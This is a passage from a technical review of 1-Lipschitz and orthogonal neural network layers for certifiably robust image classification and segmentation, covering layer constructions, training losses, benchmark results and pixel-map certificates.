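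BCOP cannot produce every orthogonal convolution. Li and colleagues found a 2 × 2 example that it misses, although a 3 × 3 BCOP kernel can reproduce it. A more practical problem is stride, which networks use to shrink the image as it passes through. The original BCOP code emulates a stride of 2 by moving each 2 × 2 block of pixels into the channels, which turns 64 channels into 256, and then applying a kernel with a stride of 1. A stride of s multiplies the number of weights by s². The computation needed for orthogonalisation grows with the cube of the number of channels, so it rises by a factor of s⁶, or 64 for a stride of 2.

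DEEL's adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) combines BCOP and RKO. For a k × k kernel with stride s, it builds a BCOP kernel of width k + 1 − s, follows it with an RKO kernel of width s and stride s, and merges them by block convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with a stride of 2 comes from a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel and a 2 × 2 RKO kernel. The BCOP kernel makes adjacent windows overlap, and the RKO kernel applies the stride. RKO is exactly orthogonal here because its width equals its stride, which is the only case where it is.

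The number of channels between the two kernels matters because two orthogonal layers in a row are not always orthogonal together. A layer that turns x into the pair (x, 0) is orthogonal, and so is a layer that keeps only the last number of a pair, but applying one after the other returns 0 for every x. To avoid this, one kernel must not increase the total number of values while the other reduces it. Boissin and colleagues ensure this by setting the intermediate number of channels to the larger of c_i and c_o/s², rounded down, where c_i and c_o are the numbers of input and output channels and s is the stride. For 64 input channels, 128 output channels and a stride of 2, the rule gives 64.

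AOC also supports three other operations that modern networks use:

- **Transposed convolution** applies the transposed matrix and so enlarges an image. Networks that label every pixel need it to return to the original size. The transpose of an orthogonal matrix is orthogonal, but methods that only emulate stride have no strided kernel to transpose.
- **Grouped convolution** divides the channels into groups and gives each its own smaller kernel, which saves computation. The layer is orthogonal if every group's kernel is. BCOP needs at least two channels, so it cannot build groups that have only one channel going in and one coming out.
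- **Dilated convolution** leaves gaps between the pixels under the kernel, so that a small kernel covers a wide area. It has the same effect as an ordinary convolution on several interleaved copies of the image at lower resolution, so orthogonality carries over if the padding is adjusted to match.

### GroupSort in place of ReLU

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. If each layer removes half of the gradient's squared norm, only about 3% of the norm is left after ten layers. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but the Lipschitz constraint prevents this.

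In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proposed GroupSort instead. It divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts the numbers within each group. The most common version, MaxMin, uses pairs and puts the larger number first. For example, it turns (−3, 2) into (2, −3), which keeps the length at about 3.6, while ReLU turns the same pair into (0, 2), which reduces the length to 2.

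Sorting never moves two vectors further apart. It leaves their distance unchanged if their numbers are already in the same order and reduces it otherwise, as with (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both become (1, 0). Around any input, GroupSort only reorders the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes back. A chain of orthogonal layers and GroupSort functions that never increases the number of values has a slope of exactly 1 in the directions it keeps, so the product of the layer constants is the chain's exact Lipschitz constant.

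Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that this result uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not automatically extend to the ℓ2 norm, which most certificates use. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that ReLU networks with suitable shortcut connections can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function that returns a single number. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with several outputs, such as class scores.

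### Pooling, normalisation and shortcuts

Pooling summarises a patch of the image in one number per channel. Average pooling is 1-Lipschitz, but over a 2 × 2 patch its constant is 1/2, so it at least halves useful differences as well as disturbances. ℓ2-norm pooling returns the square root of the sum of the squares, so a patch with the values 3, 4, 0 and 0 gives 5. If the patches don't overlap, the output has the same ℓ2 norm as the input, and the constant is 1 because the norms of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. The operation discards signs and positions within the patch. Boissin and colleagues use it in the more robust of their two networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in a thousand classes.

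Batch normalisation keeps the values inside an ordinary network in a convenient range by subtracting each channel's mean over a batch of training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The division breaks the Lipschitz bound, since a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 grows tenfold. DEEL's networks use centring, which only subtracts the mean. After training, the mean is fixed, so subtracting it does not affect the Lipschitz constant. Orthogonal layers make the division less necessary because they already keep the signal from growing or fading.

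Shortcut connections, also called residual connections, add a block's input x to its output f(x). They make deep networks easier to train. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the sum x + f(x) can have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks in a row can reach 1,024. Boissin and colleagues restore the bound with the formula

y = (x + f(αx)) / (1 + |α|),

in which training chooses α. The numerator changes by at most 1 + |α| per unit of movement in x, and the division brings this back to 1. The block can still lose signal, because x and f(αx) may partly cancel. If f(x) = −x and α = 1, the output is always zero.

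The *Orthogonium* paper describes an alternative that avoids cancellation by splitting the channels into two halves, applying f to one half, and rejoining them. This block preserves length whenever f does. The library also has a version that combines x and f(x) elementwise as √(x²/2 + f(x)²/2), with a tiny constant added for numerical stability.

### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

The attention layers of transformer networks cannot be fixed as simply. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. For each patch, attention computes a weighted average over all the patches. The weights depend on products between the patches' numbers, so attention in effect multiplies the input by itself.

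A minimal case has two patches, A and B, each a single number, with all learned weights equal to 1. When A is 0 and B is t, the products A·A and A·B are both 0, so the two patches get equal attention weights and the output for A is t/2. If A increases by a small amount δ, A·B becomes δt and B gets more weight. The output changes by about (t²/4 + 1/2)·δ. The slope is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every input. Limiting the size of the inputs would make the constant finite, but the constant would still grow at least with the square of that limit.

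Researchers have replaced the dot products in transformer attention with distances between patches or with a scaled measure of the angle between them. The distance version has a finite Lipschitz constant, but its bound gets worse as the number of patches grows. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

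### Constructions from other groups

Several other groups have built 1-Lipschitz layers. The last column of this table follows Boissin and colleagues' comparison of published code, except for the entries for BRO and LipNeXt, which that comparison does not include.

| Layer | Orthogonal? | Main extra cost | Stride, groups, dilation, transposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | Yes | Building each kernel once per training step | All four |
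| BCOP | Yes | As for AOC, but slower in the original code | Emulated stride |
| SOC | Approximately | Several convolutions for every image | Emulated stride |
| Cayley | Yes | Fourier transforms and many matrix inversions | Emulated stride, partial transposition |
| BRO | Yes | Fourier transforms and smaller inversions | Separate layers shrink the image |
| AOL | Nearly, after training | A cheap rescaling | Stride |
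| SLL | No | A cheap rescaling | None |
| LipNeXt | Yes, apart from small numerical errors | A special optimiser | No kernels; pooling shrinks the image |

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers need no iteration. Prach and Lampert divide each column i of an arbitrary matrix P by the square root of Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij, the sum of the absolute scalar products between that column and every column, including itself. They proved that no singular value of the resulting matrix exceeds 1. For two columns of length 1 with a scalar product of 0.5, the divisor is √1.5. The singular values fall from 1.22 and 0.71 to 1 and 0.58, so an input along one direction still loses 42% of its length. If the columns are perpendicular, the formula gives an exactly orthogonal matrix. Training tends to make the columns closer to perpendicular because this preserves more signal.

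SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) combine the activation function with a shortcut connection. They compute x − 2Kᵀσ(Kx + b), where σ is ReLU, b is a list of learned offsets, and an AOL-style rescaling keeps K small enough that the layer cannot amplify a disturbance. For a single number, with K = 1 and b = 0, this gives −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The layer preserves the size of the gradient in this case because it subtracts twice the ReLU output from the input.

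Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential. If A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), then exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is orthogonal. A program has to cut the series short, and unlike the error in Björck's iteration, the resulting error can make the layer amplify a disturbance. For a 2 × 2 matrix A whose exponential is a rotation by one radian, stopping after A²/2 stretches every vector by 12%. The original SOC also applies the series to each image separately, so it repeats the convolution several times even after training. DEEL's version computes the exponential of the kernel once per training step and stores it.

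Cayley layers and block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers work on the image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a set of spatial frequencies. A circular convolution multiplies the channels at each frequency by a small matrix. If each of these matrices is orthogonal, the whole convolution is orthogonal. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 frequencies, about half of which are redundant because the image consists of real numbers. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of the image, and the layers must still compute the transforms after training.

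Cayley layers obtain each matrix as (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ from a skew-symmetric A. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers, with W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix reflects a vector by reversing the part that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaving the rest unchanged. Computing W requires no iteration, and takes fewer operations when V has few columns. A single BRO layer can represent only reflections of this kind, so the network needs multiple layers to represent a wider range of transformations.

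In LipNeXt, the optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal. An ordinary training step would make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues turn each step into a small rotation and multiply the current matrix by it. Because the rotations are small, two to four terms of the exponential series after the identity are usually enough to compute them. Once per pass through the training data, a full decomposition resets every singular value to 1. No similar method is known for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Instead, it mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing. BCOP's two-pixel kernels do the same, but shift half of the channels in a single direction.

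This design scales well. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, a LipNeXt network with one billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while a BRO network with 86 million weights took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run reliably in fast 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the Fourier methods need complex numbers at higher precision. However, LipNeXt's matrices must be square, and it would not fit directly into an existing convolutional design.

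### Overhead in training and in use

Boissin and colleagues timed several layers in ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. An ordinary network took 137 milliseconds and 4.7 GB of memory per training step of 128 images. The other rows give multiples of these figures.

| Layer | Training time | Training memory | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
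| AOC | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| BCOP | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 4.86 | 2.73 | 8.55 |

AOC's training overhead falls to 25% with 256 images per step and 13% with 512. The extra time stays between 70 and 102 milliseconds in all three cases because the program builds each kernel once per step, regardless of the number of images. The paper's summary rounds the overhead to 10%. The *Orthogonium* paper gives 13% for 256 images, but the detailed timings show that this is the figure for 512.

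Most of AOC's gain over BCOP comes from better code. The original BCOP program joined the small kernels one after another in nested loops, while the AOC program joins many pairs at once. With 512 images per step, BCOP's overhead was 566 milliseconds and AOC's was 72.

These timings compare single training steps. They do not show the time added by circular padding, because the ordinary network used it too, and they exclude the extra steps that robust networks usually need.

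After training, the constraint adds no overhead. The program computes each orthogonal kernel one last time, stores its weights and discards the unconstrained ones. Each layer is then an ordinary convolution of the same size, which any neural network software can run. The same applies to BCOP and AOL, but not to the original SOC or to layers that rely on Fourier transforms. GroupSort and ℓ2-norm pooling stay in the exported network, but they require about as much computation as the operations they replace.

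### The software libraries

The DEEL programme has released three open-source libraries of such layers. Two of them work with the most widely used neural network toolkits, deel-lip with TensorFlow and TorchLip with PyTorch. Both libraries offer dense and convolutional layers that combine spectral normalisation with Björck's iteration, along with GroupSort, ℓ2-norm pooling and suitable loss functions. They can also export a trained network as an ordinary one.

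Orthogonium, released in 2025 for PyTorch, uses AOC as its default convolution and includes improved versions of SOC, AOL and SLL. Its layers take the same settings as PyTorch's own, so an engineer can replace the convolutions in an existing design one by one. The developers check the layers by writing out the matrix of a convolution for 8 × 8 images and computing its singular values, which for most layers must equal 1 to within 0.0001. They ran 1,442 tests on AOC alone, covering different combinations of stride, groups, dilation and kernel size. The library's tests also revealed an error in another group's published activation function.

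## Training for large margins and what it costs in accuracy

Orthogonal layers hold a network's Lipschitz constant at 1, so its certified radii depend only on its margins, which depend on training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how bad the scores are on the training images. If the loss falls nearly to zero as soon as the correct class scores slightly higher than the others, training stops widening the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that the resulting certified radii are correct but close to zero.

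### Why ordinary training leaves small margins

The effect is easiest to see with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, the network returns one score f(x), and y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. For a 1-Lipschitz network, |f(x)| is the certified radius. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))).

Standard software sets the temperature τ to 1. Some papers divide by the temperature instead of multiplying by it, so a high temperature in those papers corresponds to a low τ here.

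In an unconstrained network, the weights can grow to make up for any choice of τ. Take two training inputs, −1 and 1, each labeled with its own value, and the model f(x) = Wx. Every positive W classifies both correctly, but doubling W always lowers the loss, so W grows for as long as training continues. Béthune and colleagues proved more generally that if the cross-entropy of an unconstrained network approaches zero on a training set with at least two different labels, the network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. When they trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%.

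Let g be such a network and L its Lipschitz constant. The network f = g/L is 1-Lipschitz, and because L·f = g, its loss at τ = L equals the loss of g at τ = 1. Ordinary training is therefore equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at a temperature that keeps rising. At τ = 100, a correctly classified image with a radius of 0.1 has a loss of only 0.00005, so a larger radius would barely reduce the loss.

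Keeping the default τ = 1 in a 1-Lipschitz network lowers accuracy. The constraint keeps the scores small, and the loss is almost linear near zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score has magnitude 0.38 for a correctly classified image with a score of 0.5, and 0.62 for a misclassified one with a score of −0.5. Much of the training therefore widens margins that are already positive. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported for 1-Lipschitz networks to this default.

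### Temperature and hinge margin

At very high τ, minimising cross-entropy favours correct answers regardless of the size of the margin. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches log 2 − τ·y·f(x)/2, so minimising it maximises the average of y·f(x). Béthune and colleagues call this average the mean certifiable robustness. It is the mean certified radius, with the radii of misclassified images counted as negative.

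The hinge loss sets an explicit target m for the radius:

max(0, m − y · f(x)).

An image stops contributing to the loss once its radius reaches m. If m is tiny, almost every correctly classified image contributes nothing. If m is larger than any radius the network can reach, the loss is always m − y·f(x), and training again maximises the average of y·f(x). The radii of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them, so some images cannot reach m if it exceeds half the smallest distance between the classes.

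With more than two classes, the hinge loss becomes max(0, √2·ε − M), where M is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The most common benchmark budget is ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a margin of about 0.2. Subtracting √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy also trains the network for a chosen budget.

### The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss

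DEEL's own loss comes from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two classes of images is the smallest average distance that the images of one class must move to take the places of the other. If the plan that achieves this minimum moves x to z, every 1-Lipschitz function f satisfies f(x) − f(z) ≤ ‖x − z‖. Averaging this inequality over the whole plan shows that the mean score of the first class can exceed that of the second by at most the Wasserstein distance. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the best 1-Lipschitz function reaches this limit.

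Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, point out that the Lipschitz constraint is built into this problem. Without it, a network could increase the difference between the means without limit by scaling up its scores. The optimal function also drops by exactly one unit per unit of distance along every transport path, which is the slope that makes a certificate tight.

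However, maximising the difference between the class means can give a bad classifier. Suppose the negative class has 60% of its members at 0 and 40% at 2 on a line, and the positive class has 40% at 1 and 60% at 3. A 1-Lipschitz function with scores of −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 classifies every point correctly, and its class means differ by 1. The line f(x) = x − 1.5 misclassifies the points at 1 and 2, but its class means differ by 1.4, so it scores higher on this criterion. Shifting the line up or down still leaves at least 20% of the data misclassified. Béthune and colleagues proved that in the worst case the error comes arbitrarily close to 50%, even though the classes do not overlap.

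Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a hinge term. In the notation of Béthune and colleagues, the hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein (HKR) loss is

−y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

The first term pushes the two classes apart, and the second penalises images that are misclassified or too close to the boundary. In the example above, with m = 0.5, the correct function becomes the best one once α exceeds 0.5. Serrurier and colleagues proved that the combined loss still corresponds to a transport problem, but one whose plan may give some images up to 1 + α times their normal weight. The extra weight goes to the closest pairs from opposite classes, which are the hardest to separate. For more than two classes, they give each class its own 1-Lipschitz score, apply the two-class loss to that class against all the others, and add up the losses.

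| Loss | Favours accuracy | Favours a large average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | High τ | τ near 0 |
| Hinge | Small m | m beyond any reachable radius |
| HKR | Large α with small m | α = 0 |

Serrurier and colleagues tested the loss on detecting eyeglasses in 128 × 128 pixel photographs of faces. The HKR network classified 96.07% of undisturbed pictures correctly, and an unconstrained network of the same design, trained on adversarial examples, reached 98.04%. At a budget of 5, or about six grey levels per colour value, a strong optimisation-based attack reduced the HKR network to 56.44% and the other to 13.17%. Under a simple one-step attack, the unconstrained network did better, with 82.96% against 64.01% for the HKR network. These figures measure empirical robustness and are not certificates. The paper also used an estimated scaling factor for convolutions, which could let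 the network's Lipschitz constant exceed 1.

### Spending a limited margin

Later losses are designed to distribute the margin better among images. One subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy of every correctly classified image, which rewards larger margins without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot produce large margins on all images of a big dataset at once, because the constraint limits how complex its scores can be. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy, computed with an offset, by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after the offset. An image with a large margin has a p near 1 and contributes little to training, which leaves more capacity for the others.

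On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 from 36.4% to 37.6% and ordinary accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3%. These gains are useful but small next to the effects of network size and training data.

### Whether the constraint reduces classification power

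Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any decision boundary that an ordinary network can, because dividing an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. 1-Lipschitz networks had been thought unable to represent complicated decisions because of their low accuracy.

The argument is correct, but it guarantees only accuracy, and the certified radii stay as small as before. It also doesn't show whether a network built from orthogonal layers can learn such boundaries in practice. To test this, Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 training images random labels and trained a 1-Lipschitz network on them until it reached 99.96% accuracy. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network had to memorise the images one by one. This is good evidence that the layers are flexible enough, but it doesn't show how well such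 networks classify new images, because random labels can't be predicted, or how large their certified radii are.

In the same paper, a small network with about 400,000 weights reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images without shortcut connections, batch normalisation or dropout (switching off random units during training). That was a respectable result in 2022, and DEEL has since passed it. When the team varied τ, m and α, the small networks' results fell along a common curve, with higher accuracy accompanied by lower robustness.

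In theory, accuracy and robustness need not conflict at small perturbation budgets. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly with a radius of at least r. Beyond that point, a larger radius for one image requires a smaller radius for another. Béthune and colleagues describe the two extremes of this tradeoff. The signed distance function of the most accurate possible classifier gives the largest certificates available without losing accuracy. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein solution has the highest mean certifiable robustness, but its accuracy may be little better than guessing.

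The perturbation budgets used in benchmarks seem to lie well within the range where a classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) notes that people classify the benchmark images accurately and that imperceptible perturbations do not change their answers, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. The accuracy that 1-Lipschitz networks lose in practice therefore needs another explanation.

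### Why regression is different

A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change it. In regression, the output itself is the answer. If the correct output is 3x for inputs between 0 and 1, it rises by 3 over that range, while a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 1. Even the best 1-Lipschitz approximation, x + 1, is wrong by 1 at both ends. Adding layers or data cannot reduce this error.

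Multiplying the network's output by 3 would solve the problem, but it would also raise the Lipschitz constant to 3, so a disturbance of length ε could move the output by up to 3ε. In regression, the engineer has to choose a constant at least as large as the steepest slope the task requires and accept a weaker guarantee. Béthune and colleagues concede that the constraint reduces expressive power in regression. Their argument therefore applies to a runway detector's class scores but not to its bounding-box coordinates.

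### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, which introduced DEEL's AOC layers, gives the clearest measurement of the trade-off. The researchers trained two networks for each dataset, one with loss parameters that favour accuracy and one with parameters that favour robustness. On ImageNet, both networks had 53.1 million weights. The first classified 68.2% of the test images correctly, but none of them could be certified at a radius of 36/255. The second had an accuracy of 42.1% and a certified accuracy of 26.3% at that radius. Changing the loss parameters therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 points and raised certified accuracy by 26 points. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss as well, because the robust network also had 18 times as many weights as the accurate one.

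The following table gives ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at ε = 36/255, both in percent. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their BRO layers, and the LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues. The first row shows approximate results for two well-known unconstrained networks, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Larger unconstrained networks do considerably better.

| Network | CIFAR-10 ordinary | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet ordinary | ImageNet certified |
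|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained ResNet | 93 | No useful certificate | 73 | No useful certificate |
| AOC, set for accuracy | 91.5 | 0 | 68.2 | 0 |
| AOC, set for robustness | 74.0 | 64.3 | 42.1 | 26.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| BRONet with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | Not reported | Not reported |

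The AOC networks tuned for accuracy come within a few points of the ordinary ones. This supports Béthune and colleagues' claim that most of the loss in accuracy appears only when training also aims for large radii. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has reduced that loss to about 8 points without extra images. With extra images it almost eliminated the loss, but it needed 512 million weights, several hundred times as many as ResNet-56. On ImageNet, LipNeXt is still 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and more than a quarter of its correct answers have no certificate at this budget.

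The same ε is also a weaker requirement on larger images. Spread evenly, a perturbation of 36/255 changes each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 grey levels, but at the usual ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels it changes each value by only 0.09. On ImageNet, ε = 1 is closer to the CIFAR-10 test, at about 0.66 grey levels. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for ε = 1. Its ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the network in the table, which also has two billion weights, and its certified accuracy at ε = 1 was 22.4%. For a runway image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the equivalent ε would be about 4.5.

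Which network is best also depends on the budget. Hu and colleagues list these results for CIFAR-10, without generated images:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million weights | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

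By certified accuracy at ε = 108/255, the networks rank in exactly the reverse order of their ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy at a single small ε is therefore a poor guide to how a network would do at a larger one.

Certified accuracy rises slowly with network size. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points at ε = 36/255 and by 1.3 points at ε = 1. DEEL's robust AOC network has essentially the same construction as the original BCOP network of 2019 but 16 times as many weights, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 6 points higher. The choice of layer matters less than size. Lai and colleagues tested seven types of Lipschitz layer in the same overall design, with generated data and the same loss, and certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

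All of these certificates concern image labels, not boxes.

### Why robust training needs more data

If the layers are flexible enough and robust classifiers exist, the remaining suspect is the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert proved that learning a robust classifier can require exponentially more data than learning an accurate one. Their construction for a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, works as follows:

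1. Each example has 22 large features, each equal to +1 or −1. A fixed rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million possible combinations, but the rule was drawn at random and has no pattern.
2. A 23rd feature is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.
3. A classifier that reads the 23rd feature is always right, and it is trivial to learn.
4. An attacker with a tiny budget can set that feature to zero. The classifier must then use the other 22, but the training set has covered at most 1.2% of their combinations. For the rest it can only guess, so its average accuracy under attack is at most 50.6%.

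A perfect robust classifier exists, because someone who knew the rule could apply it to the 22 large features, which a small disturbance cannot flip. But the training data do not contain enough information to find this classifier.

Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. They projected the images onto directions in which they hardly differ and could still train accurate classifiers on the result. An ordinary network can use these faint differences, but a small disturbance is enough to erase them, so a robust network has to learn from the remaining evidence, which is harder to learn from. They also found that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images with large margins but do not achieve the same on new images. This suggests that the problem is generalisation, which agrees with the random-label result. *Robust Image Classification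 with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) also identifies the amount of training data as a key factor in performance.

The temperature τ affects how much training data a network needs. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At low τ, accuracy on new images soon matched accuracy on the training images, but both levelled off early. At higher τ, the networks could reach higher accuracy but needed more training images before the two accuracies matched.

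According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. Labeled photographs are expensive, so most teams add images generated by a diffusion model. Generated images seem to add less accuracy than real ones. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to the 50,000 real images, which is more than six doublings and would add over 30 points at that rate. BRONet's certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points, from 70.6% to 78.3%. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images added about 3 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules differed, and the rate of 5 points per doubling may not hold for larger training sets.

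Generated images do solve one problem, the loss of certified accuracy as networks grow. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on CIFAR-10 without extra data, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. With generated images, the network with 512 million weights beat the one with 256 million on both measures, with a certified accuracy of 81.7% against 79.2%. Béthune and colleagues proved that, with a suitable margin m, enough data prevent a 1-Lipschitz network of any size from overfitting. However, the number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of colour values in an image, so the bound does not rule out overfitting at realistic dataset sizes.

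Brau and colleagues doubt that generated data can keep helping indefinitely, citing the computation required for adversarial training as a comparison. The strongest adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under attack, at a much larger perturbation budget than 36/255 and without certificates. Its developers estimated that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they had used.

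## Certificates for pixel maps and prediction sets

Some networks return more than one label per image. A segmentation network produces a map by assigning each pixel a class, such as runway, grass or sky. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible classes. The Lipschitz condition can certify both kinds of output because it limits how much a disturbance can change the scores they depend on.

### Adding up the radii of pixels

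Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, a DEEL paper from December 2025, extended Lipschitz certificates from single labels to pixel maps. Their method gives the largest number of pixels that a disturbance of length ε could make wrong:

1. Compute a certified radius for each pixel in the same way as for a single label, by dividing the gap between its two highest scores by √2·L. A pixel that the network already misclassifies gets a radius of 0.
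2. The Lipschitz condition limits the change in the whole map of scores to a length of L·ε. The square of this length is the sum of the squared changes at the individual pixels.
3. To change the class of a pixel with radius R, a disturbance has to move that pixel's scores by at least L·R. It can therefore change a group of pixels only if their squared radii add up to no more than ε².
4. The worst case spends this budget on the weakest pixels. Sort the pixels from the smallest radius to the largest, and add their squared radii until the next one would take the total above ε².

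In *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, his slides for an ANITI meeting, Massena (2026) describes this as a knapsack problem, in which attacking each pixel uses up part of a limited budget.

Suppose a map has four correctly classified pixels with radii of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.30, and ε is 0.1. The squared radii are 0.0025, 0.0064, 0.01 and 0.09, and the budget ε² is 0.01. The first two add up to 0.0089, and the third would raise the total to 0.0189, so at most two pixels can change and the certified pixel accuracy is 50%. Checking each pixel separately would certify only the last one, because the other three have radii of 0.1 or less. Each of those three might change under some disturbance of this size, but no single disturbance can change them all.

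The same sum also gives a lower bound on the size of disturbance needed to change a given number of pixels. Changing three of these pixels requires a disturbance of length at least √0.0189, or about 0.14, and changing all four requires at least 0.33.

In a large image, even very small radii can usefully limit the share of pixels that a disturbance can change. A 1024 × 1024 map has about a million pixels. If every pixel had a radius of 0.001, a disturbance of length 0.1 could change at most 10,000 of them, or about 1%. With radii of 0.0001, the limit would be a million pixels, or about 95%.

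### Results on street scenes

Massena and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a dataset of traffic scenes with 19 classes such as road, car and person. They rebuilt DeepLabV3, a common convolutional network for segmentation, with Lipschitz-constrained layers and trained it with the temperature-scaled loss that Béthune and colleagues proposed for classifiers. On 1024 × 1024 pixel images, the certified pixel accuracy was 81.80% at ε = 0.1 and 77.34% at ε = 0.17. Running the network and computing the certificate took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor.

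These budgets are very small for images of this size. A disturbance of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 0.014 grey levels. The certificates cover about a tenth of the budget that Lébé and colleagues used to attack their runway detectors.

The constraint also reduces accuracy somewhat. When Massena and colleagues trained the network for accuracy alone, it labelled 92.07% of the pixels correctly, against 94.41% for the same design without the constraint. The gap was larger in mean intersection over union (51.80 against 64.55), which compares the predicted and true areas of each class and gives every class equal weight. This suggests that the constrained network did worse mainly on classes that cover few pixels. This version was also too fragile for useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues trained the certified network at a lower temperature.

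### Comparison with SegCertify

The main alternative for large segmentation networks is randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and counts the votes for each class. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted it to pixel maps with SegCertify, which had to solve two problems. A single unstable pixel can make a certificate for the whole map fail. And if each pixel has its own certificate with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a map of a million pixels could contain about a thousand false certificates.

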